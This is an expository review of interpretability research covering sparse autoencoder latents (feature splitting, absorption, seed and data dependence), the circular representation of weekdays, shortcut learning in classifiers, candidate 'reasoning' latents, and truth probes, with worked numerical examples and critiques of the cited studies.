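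## How far sparse autoencoders separate the mixture

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for better units, ideally with one latent for each feature, instead of writing several labels for a mixed neuron.

The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a transformer that had one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use, and a team at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues found that automatic labels also worked much better for latents than for neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each input. (Kopf and colleagues' scores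 show no clear advantage for latents, but they compare different models.)

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example from the 2023 SAE in which only four latents are noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Their labels are forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Together these labels describe the word's role fairly well, though Grindrod picked the example for being unusually clean. A different SAE trained on the same activations could divide them differently, which would change the labels even though the network was the same.

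### Splitting and combining

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for Base64 text split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text in a larger SAE. A digit in a Base64 string activates the Base64 latent in the smaller SAE and the latent for digits in Base64 in the larger one. Both labels are correct, and the language model's activation is the same in both cases.

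Larger SAEs also combine properties into single latents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own, so only one is active at a time. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between them, reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combined latents, although none of them represents blue in general.

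Leask and colleagues tested what larger SAEs add by inserting latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because they overlapped with latents already there. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

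A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke a latent for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Some latents can therefore be broken down further, but this doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those pieces. The second SAE could give the same result if the network had a separate direction for Einstein that was merely close to the directions for other German scientists.

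### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the label still looks right. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in cases like this, training favours an SAE whose first latent is inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

Let p be the direction for "starts with L" and c the direction for "lion", perpendicular and each of length 1. The network's activation is p on other L-words and p + c on "lion". Here are two SAEs that both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

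| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the L latent | p | p |
| Decoder direction of the lion latent | c | (p + c)/√2 |
| Active on another L-word | L at 1 | L at 1 |
| Active on "lion" | L at 1, lion at 1 | lion at 1.41 |
| Sum of activations on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing SAE's encoder must turn the L latent off on "lion". It can do this by reading the direction p − c, which gives 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. Both SAEs have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss. That penalty is lower for the absorbing SAE every time "lion" appears.

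This works only because "lion" always starts with L. If c could occur without p, the absorbing SAE could not reproduce c alone. Its best reconstruction would activate the lion latent at 0.71 and leave a squared error of 0.5. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each got a clean latent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding when both were present.

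They also traced a case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but is inactive on "short", which has its own latent. The "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter of "short", but ablation had no significant effect once they had removed the S component from the latent's direction. The "short" latent therefore carries spelling information that its label omits, and the label "starts with S" is too broad for the main latent.

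Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Grindrod describes a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which reduces the problem by arranging latents in nested groups and training the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If the L latent is in a small group and the lion latent isn't, then when the L latent doesn't fire on "lion", the small group's reconstruction has an error that the lion latent can't correct.

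### Different seeds, different latents

The latents also depend on the random seed used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

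By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of latents with a counterpart rose only slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

A good label doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear under another seed. One latent's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 in detection, but the latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared under more seeds had better label scores. SAEs of the older kind, trained with a penalty on summed activations, agreed more than top-k SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this kind had found agreement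 above 90 per cent on GPT-2.

The unshared latents may matter less than we would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the information relevant to the network's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect, and they were mostly rare and responded to surface details of the text.

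Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, though each run divides them up differently. Suppose three latents point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and an SAE trained with another seed learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. The new latents can still rebuild every point in the plane, but none has a similarity above 0.5 with any of the old ones. All three would count as unshared, although both SAEs had found the same plane. Labeling the plane would then make more sense than labeling the latents.

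### More training data

Two SAEs might also differ because neither has had enough data. In October 2026 Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's test for shared latents. The table gives the share for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. (BatchTopK is a variant of top-k that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.)

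| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

After 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference SAE, but almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched those in the reference. Label scores sometimes fell as training data increased. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual tests long before its individual latents stop changing. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, while the reference latent responded to mathematical expressions and code.

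These figures may overstate how well the SAEs agree. In two of the three matched pairs the paper lists, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random values. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

More data alone also can't guarantee that two SAEs will have the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if there is a single best set, ignoring order, and training finds it. If several sets are equally good, as in the rotated plane, two SAEs could still differ even with unlimited data.

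### The most dominant latents

An average over thousands of latents gives a rarely active latent as much weight as one that is always active. Zhang and Wang (2026) propose in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an SAE should provide "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, every concept would have exactly one latent, every latent would be used and stand for exactly one concept, and only a few latents would be active at once.

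They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. To find out which latents matter most, they measured dominance:

dominance of a latent = average over inputs of (its activation / total activation of all latents)

They divided the latents of each SAE into four groups by dominance. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent, based on texts that activated it strongly. To test the label, they gave a language model three new texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and asked it to rank them by activation using only the label. Random guessing would give the right order 17 per cent of the time.

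The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 per cent on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1 per cent. The gap was about five points or more for top-k and BatchTopK SAEs, while two of the seven architectures showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant latents are more polysemantic. But the average gap of 2.3 points is modest, and a latent with a single broad content could also be hard to rank. The dominant latents also did worse in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, which is better evidence because the researchers could check directly whether a latent was active only within one concept.

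Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many of these redundant pairings as the average active latent.

Some redundant latents produce the same effect in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the network's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). Labels based on inputs would describe these latents as unrelated and leave out their shared effect. In absorption, by contrast, a general latent is inactive where a specific one activates in its place.

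### Testing hundreds of latents at once

With so many latents, some will seem to track any given property by chance. If 32,768 latents had nothing to do with sentiment, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still pick out about 1,640 of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. A program generates copies that imitate the correlations among the real latents, without using the sentiment of the texts. A classifier then predicts sentiment from the real latents and the copies together, and each latent's score is

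W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent that adds no information about sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of latents scoring below −t therefore indicates how many useless ones score above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

If the method's assumptions hold, at most 10 per cent of the latents it selects are false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 passed. About 13 of these could be expected to be false discoveries.

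The other 383 latents need not be noise or spurious correlations, although the paper describes them that way. A latent could track dates perfectly but carry no information about sentiment. A latent that duplicates another may also fail the paper's test, because it adds no information if the classifier already has the other one. The 10 per cent guarantee is also uncertain, since it requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates their distribution with a bell curve, which fits poorly if their values are never negative and often exactly zero.

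### The circle of weekdays

So far each property has had a single direction, but some contents seem to need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in a network's activations. If Monday is day 0, day k has the position

(cos(k × 360°/7), sin(k × 360°/7))

The first coordinate alone can't separate Tuesday from Sunday, since both have the value 0.62. The two coordinates together identify the day, and advancing one day rotates the point by about 51 degrees. An SAE can cover the circle with a group of latents, as Leask and colleagues note for GPT-2. But even if each day had its own latent, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" would leave out the order of the days, which depends on the latents' directions relative to one another.

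The points between two days on the circle might stand for times between them. The 2024 paper found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" moved a day towards the next one and "very early" towards the previous one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested the idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

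They also steered the model partway from one day to the next, which hardly changed the hour it predicted for a train's departure. Steering by the same amount along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle, moved the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved around the circle at a steady pace in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They found no ordinary text that the model placed between the days on the circle.

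"Day of the week" is therefore a reasonable label for the plane, but "time within the week" would be wrong. The circle looks continuous mainly because the researchers drew a curve through seven points.

### Whether a latent has content by itself

In the absorption example, whether the L latent covers "lion" depends on what another latent does. Holists about meaning think such dependence is normal because, on their view, an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Grindrod defends a holist account of language models, in which "king" gets its meaning from its closeness to words such as "queen" and "prince".

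SAEs raise a possible objection to this account. If the activation for "king" is a sum of latents for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", its meaning might come from those parts instead of its neighbours. Grindrod replies that the parts of an activation need not be parts of a meaning. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut the sheets into strips and rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips would mean nothing. Latents are better candidates for parts of meaning than the strips are, because people can interpret them, but many are too specific to be basic meanings. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included latents for roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries. Grindrod therefore places latents in the same network of similarities as words, so that they too get their meaning from their neighbours.

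The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning unstable. Two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, and we can't choose between the spaces from the distances within each. Grindrod answers that a word has the same meaning in two spaces to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both.

Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs, trained from different seeds, both had a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often". The two latents had a similarity of 0.97 and nearly identical labels, although more than half of the other latents differed. If a latent's content depended on all the others, such a match would be surprising. A holist could reply that neighbourhoods recur across seeds even when individual latents don't, as Gerasimov and colleagues' recurring subspaces suggest. Comparing the neighbours of shared latents across seeds would test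 this.

Grindrod raises the further difficulty that infinitely many directions lie between any two, and a network of similarities can't have a node for each. Grindrod replies that, intuitively, nothing meaningful should lie halfway between salt and air conditioning. Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence for this in one case, as they found nothing in the gaps between weekdays.

One can also accept that other latents shape a latent's content during training and deny that they are part of what gives it that content afterwards. If someone deletes the lion latent from a finished ReLU SAE, the L latent's activations stay exactly the same, because its encoder reads only the network's activation. (In a top-k SAE, where latents compete for a fixed number of places, deleting one can change which others are active.)

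Relations between latents may also not be enough to determine what any of them represents. If the weekdays formed a perfectly regular circle, moving every label one place along would leave all the distances unchanged, so the distances couldn't show which point is Monday. The real circle is slightly irregular, and Sunday may lie closer to "church" than Monday does, so a holist could use a larger network of relations to tell them apart. But the easiest way to find the latent for Monday is to see which word activates it, which relies on its relation to the input rather than to other latents.

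## Why features, probes and labels follow correlated proxies

The label "Monday" is easy to check, because researchers can look for the word. Labels such as "reasoning" and "truth" are harder to check. Written reasoning tends to contain phrases like "let's break this down", and true statements tend to be widely believed. Researchers can therefore easily mistake a unit that tracks those phrases or popular belief for one that represents reasoning or truth.

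A property can be confused with its proxy in the network, in the tool that picks out the unit, or in the label. Suppose nearly every horse in a classifier's training photographs wears a saddle. The network may have learned to detect saddles and output "horse" when it finds one. Or it may detect horses and saddles separately, but a probe for horses, trained on the same kind of photograph, may find the saddle direction instead. Or a unit that reliably detects saddles may be mislabeled "horse", like the earlier riding-equipment unit.

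Photographs of wild horses and of saddles on racks help to tell these apart. If the network misses the wild horses and classifies the racks as horses, it has learned the proxy, and relabeling the unit won't fix that. If the network classifies both correctly but the unit responds to the saddles, the problem is in the tool or the label. The researcher can then train a new probe on photographs in which horses and saddles occur independently. If this probe finds a direction for horses, and changing the activation along it changes the output as expected, then the original search missed something in the network. The old unit may still detect saddles reliably, so a researcher who only wanted to describe it can relabel it, but one who wanted a horse unit would need to search again.

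### Why training accepts a proxy

If two properties coincide throughout the training data, the loss is the same whichever one the network relies on. Suppose a layer contains a signal h for horses and a signal s for saddles. On pictures of saddled horses, h = 1 and s = 2, and on all other pictures both are 0. The next layer computes

output = w₁h + w₂s

and should give 1 for horses and 0 for everything else. The weights (1, 0), which use only the horse signal, do this perfectly. So do the weights (0, 0.5), which use only the saddle signal.

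Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so the saddle weight grows twice as fast as the horse weight. If both start from zero, training ends at (0.2, 0.4), since 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The output is then 0.2 for a wild horse and 0.8 for a saddle on a rack.

In a real network, a simple property such as a colour or a texture tends to have this advantage, because early layers already detect it and the network needs to learn little more to use it. A few wild horses in the training data would help. They would eventually push this small model's weights to (1, 0), the only solution that fits every picture. But the push comes only from these exceptions, so it is weak when they are rare, and a large network can memorise them instead.

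### Shortcuts in image and text classifiers

In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to rely on the snow. Two years later Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a shortcut that classifiers had learned without anyone intending it. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the object by its shape, while standard image classifiers usually relied on texture. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning".

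A network may not use a correlation that exists in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a correlation exists in the data and whether a text classifier uses it. Its main example is MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it, so a model could do fairly well on pairs with "never" without understanding them.

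In UNMASK, a language model proposes patterns of this kind and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are correlated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data. The next test uses pairs where the pattern is present but its usual answer is wrong. A model that relies on "never" should label too many of these pairs as contradictions. Finally, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edits. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it reliably lowers the tested model's probability for the usual answer, by more than about three percentage points on MNLI.

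Ten MNLI patterns passed the statistical test. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01. On HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on shared words, BERT scored about 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and RoBERTa scored about 74 per cent.

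The count of nine may be too high. When several patterns occurred in one example, the edits removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. The edits also can't hold everything else fixed, although 94 of the 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava audited preserved the correct answer.

In each of two film review data sets, ten patterns predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and the method identified none of them as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words such as "awful" are what the task measures, so they are not spurious. But the test can't show that the model ignores these words. An edit that removes "awful" but has to keep the review negative will probably replace it with another negative word, so the prediction should stay much the same even if the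 model relies entirely on such words.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when it contains the information needed to avoid it. In CivilComments, a data set of online comments, mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer, using examples balanced for the patterns they had found. Accuracy on the worst combination of label and demographic group rose from 59 to 72 per cent. The earlier layers were unchanged, so they must already have contained the necessary information. On MNLI, retraining only the final layer did not produce a similar gain. A new probe's success therefore doesn't rule out that the network has learned a proxy. Ruling that out requires checking the network's output on examples where the proxy and the intended property differ.

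BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, but newer kinds of data also contain shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score chatbot answers. In one section, most of the strongest patterns marking rejected answers involved length and formatting. They didn't test a model there, so this shows only that the shortcut is available.

### "Reasoning" latents

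Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examine a proxy that may come from the interpretability tool in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (also titled *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*). Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are especially common in written reasoning.

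Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts of each kind and cut them to 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or from answers to general questions, and the ordinary text came mostly from the web. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each excerpt and computed

d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

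For each combination of model, layer and data, they kept up to 100 latents with the highest d. In the 14 main combinations, the average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 1 would mean that a random piece of reasoning activates the latent more than a random piece of ordinary text 76 per cent of the time.

A latent that represents reasoning in general should rank highly on both sources of reasoning. In the six comparisons that Ma and colleagues report, the top 100 latents for one source and the top 100 for the other had only 11 to 32 in common.

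To count as a genuine reasoning latent, a candidate had to activate much more on reasoning than on other text, not activate on other text merely because it contained phrases typical of reasoning, and keep activating when the same reasoning was reworded. Selection by contrast tests only whether the latent activates more on reasoning.

To test whether latents responded to typical phrases, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences that activated each candidate latent most strongly. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary excerpts, usually three tokens out of 64, and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered excerpts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and used whichever had the largest effect. A latent counted as responding if the insertion raised its activation by a statistically significant amount, with an effect size (d) of at least 0.2.

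By this standard, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates responded in the main configurations. The paper gives this range for all 22 configurations, but its appendices include two at 43 per cent and two at 95 and 96 per cent. A d of 0.2 is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, an altered excerpt would score higher than an unaltered one only 56 per cent of the time. If we count only effects of 0.5 or more, the range in the main configurations is 29 to 75 per cent.

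In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the response, though often not all of it.

### Written counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in total. Gemini received a latent's strongest tokens and excerpts and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote texts that fit the proposal but contained no reasoning. Such a text was a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. Gemini also reworded reasoning that had activated the latent, and a reworded text was a counterexample if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini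 had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

None of the 248 latents passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 latents from the supplementary configurations also failed. One latent seemed to respond to a stated purpose followed by steps and obligations. It was active on travel advice that began "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to", but not on a reworded explanation of image captioning. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china.

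I think some of these failures are due more to the label than to the latent. Someone who works out how to pack china one piece at a time is arguably reasoning about it, and "step-by-step plans" might be a good label for that latent. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and judged the result, and a search for the worst case can find counterexamples to labels that are right on most inputs. Researchers should run the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as "French text", to see how often a good label passes.

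Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked latents from one layer, adding each latent's direction scaled to twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The table shows the model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Latent | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
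| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls the changes minimal, which is true only of latent 578. Guessing on the four-option science questions would give 25 per cent, so a score of 13.6 per cent suggests that steering disrupted the model's answers altogether. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the latents represent, and Ma and colleagues give it little weight themselves. They note that a latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and perhaps then check its work, without representing anything about reasoning.

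### Why a sparsity penalty keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might find the cue and miss the reasoning. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and g is everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. In this model, g is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over n other directions. The directions are all perpendicular and the SAE has a latent for each, so it could rebuild h exactly if there were no sparsity penalty.

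Let x be the component of h along one of these directions. With a penalty of strength λ, the best value for the corresponding latent is

z = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

Every latent therefore shrinks by λ/2, and components smaller than λ/2 become zero. This reduces the cue only once, but it reduces the variable part in every direction. The variable part's components also get smaller as n grows, because each has a typical size of b/√n.

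Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue then keeps an activation of 0.9, or 81 per cent of its squared length, however large n is. The variable part does much worse when it has many directions:

| Directions (n) | Typical component | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The theorem gives an upper limit on the last column:

share kept ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

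This falls roughly exponentially as n grows. A similar result holds for top-k SAEs. If 10 latents can be active at once and the variable part covers 1,000 directions, the SAE captures at most 17 per cent of it. A network could therefore contain much reasoning-related structure while its SAE captured mainly the cue.

This conclusion depends on the variable part being spread evenly, like noise. Real reasoning may vary more systematically, with one passage splitting a problem into cases and another working backwards from the answer. If each passage used just one of the 100 directions at full strength, that direction's latent would keep an activation of 0.9, the same as the cue's latent. The SAE would then have latents for particular kinds of reasoning, but still none for reasoning in general.

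Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn. They also say reasoning may be spread over many latents, mixed with cues in a single latent, or stored nonlinearly. Their results are good evidence against labeling a single latent "reasoning" just because it ranks highly in a contrast, but they don't show that the networks lack representations of reasoning.

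### Searching for truth without labels

A probe for truth could reveal when a language model writes something that its own activations mark as false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find such a probe without telling it which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself doesn't separate them. It then trains a linear probe to assign probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts, using the loss

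loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the right term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers still need a few labels to tell which output means true.

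Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no property of a question can be consistent in this way, although Burns and colleagues had expected few properties other than truth to be. For example, a probe has a loss of zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't.

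A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction that combines the word with the answer. Activations must be positive along that direction when "banana" is present and the answer is "Yes", or when "banana" is absent and the answer is "No", and negative in the other two cases. Although a network seems to have little use for such a direction, when Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to prompts about reviews, the probes often separated the prompts by that word instead of by the reviews' sentiment. When the prompts mentioned a character's opinion, the probes often tracked the opinion. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that the consistency loss may matter little, because the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised methods account for much of CCS's performance. CCS may therefore tend to find whichever property stands out most in the activations.

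*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a partial remedy. It clusters the texts by their activations and normalises each cluster separately. If the texts with "banana" form one cluster and the rest form another, normalising removes the difference between the two clusters. The method should help less when the proxy is closely correlated with truth, such as what most people believe, because removing the proxy could also remove information about truth.

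### Negated sentences

Probes trained with labels can follow a proxy too. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an earlier set of supervised truth classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this failure across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B by training probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and testing them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

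Let r be +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The truth of the statement is then

t = r × p

Disc colour in Othello had the same form. An affirmative sentence is true exactly when its terms go together, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn that Paris goes with France without learning anything about truth. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were right on nearly all affirmative sentences and wrong on nearly all negated ones, as a probe for that association would be. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked on both.

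Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues think the second dimension reflects a stage in the computation. If so, the early probes followed the association because the network had computed little else by then.

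*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar reversal in the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B. A direction based on affirmative sentences ranked a true statement above a false one 98 per cent of the time on affirmative sentences, but only 8 per cent of the time on negated ones. A general direction, based on both kinds, did so 95 per cent of the time on negated sentences. Vicidomini also computed the main direction of difference between true and false statements from a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, without marking which were negated. As with CCS, the most prominent direction was not the one for truth, since its cosine similarity was 0.96 with the affirmative-based direction and only 0.16 with the general one.

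Leaving out the full stop at the end of a sentence can give a probe a shortcut. Vicidomini's pairs differ in their last word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without a full stop, the final activation belongs to that word, so a probe can rely partly on which word it is. If both sentences end with a full stop, the final token is the same in both, and the network has to carry any information about the answer to that token.

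*How High Is 0.6?* compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. When researchers trained this classifier on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements with "smaller", it got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers go together in true statements. In the same test, the truth probe for a 13-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.07, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.55. When the training data included both "larger" and "smaller", both probes scored 0.97 on a new task, Spanish–English translations, on which the wording-only classifier scored 0.49. Including training examples in which the proxy gives the wrong answer therefore seems to work well, provided that researchers have thought of the proxy.

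### Likelihood and common belief

A truth probe might also follow how likely a sentence is to appear in text. True affirmative sentences are usually more likely than false ones. Negation can reverse this order. The false sentence "Paris is not in France" may be more likely than the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia", because "Paris" and "France" occur together so often. A probe that follows likelihood should therefore do badly on negated sentences. The middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues do well on them, which is evidence that these probes do not follow likelihood.

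Common belief is much harder to rule out. People who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it isn't in Australia, so a probe for common belief would pass the negation test. It would also satisfy the consistency loss of CCS. Misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, can distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for common belief. If a probe marks this claim as true, it may be following common belief, or the network may have got the fact wrong. The test is therefore informative only for misconceptions on which the network gives the right answer.

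Arithmetic also helps test whether a probe follows popular belief, because few people have an opinion about whether 37 + 15 = 52 until they work it out. Poulis and colleagues found that, in a late layer, a probe trained on one-operation sums like this transferred well to statements about cities (a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance). This suggests that the probe follows something broader than popular belief, at least in these cases. With two operations, transfer was weak unless the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. That instruction also changed the probes. For simple facts, the directions found with and without it were almost perpendicular.

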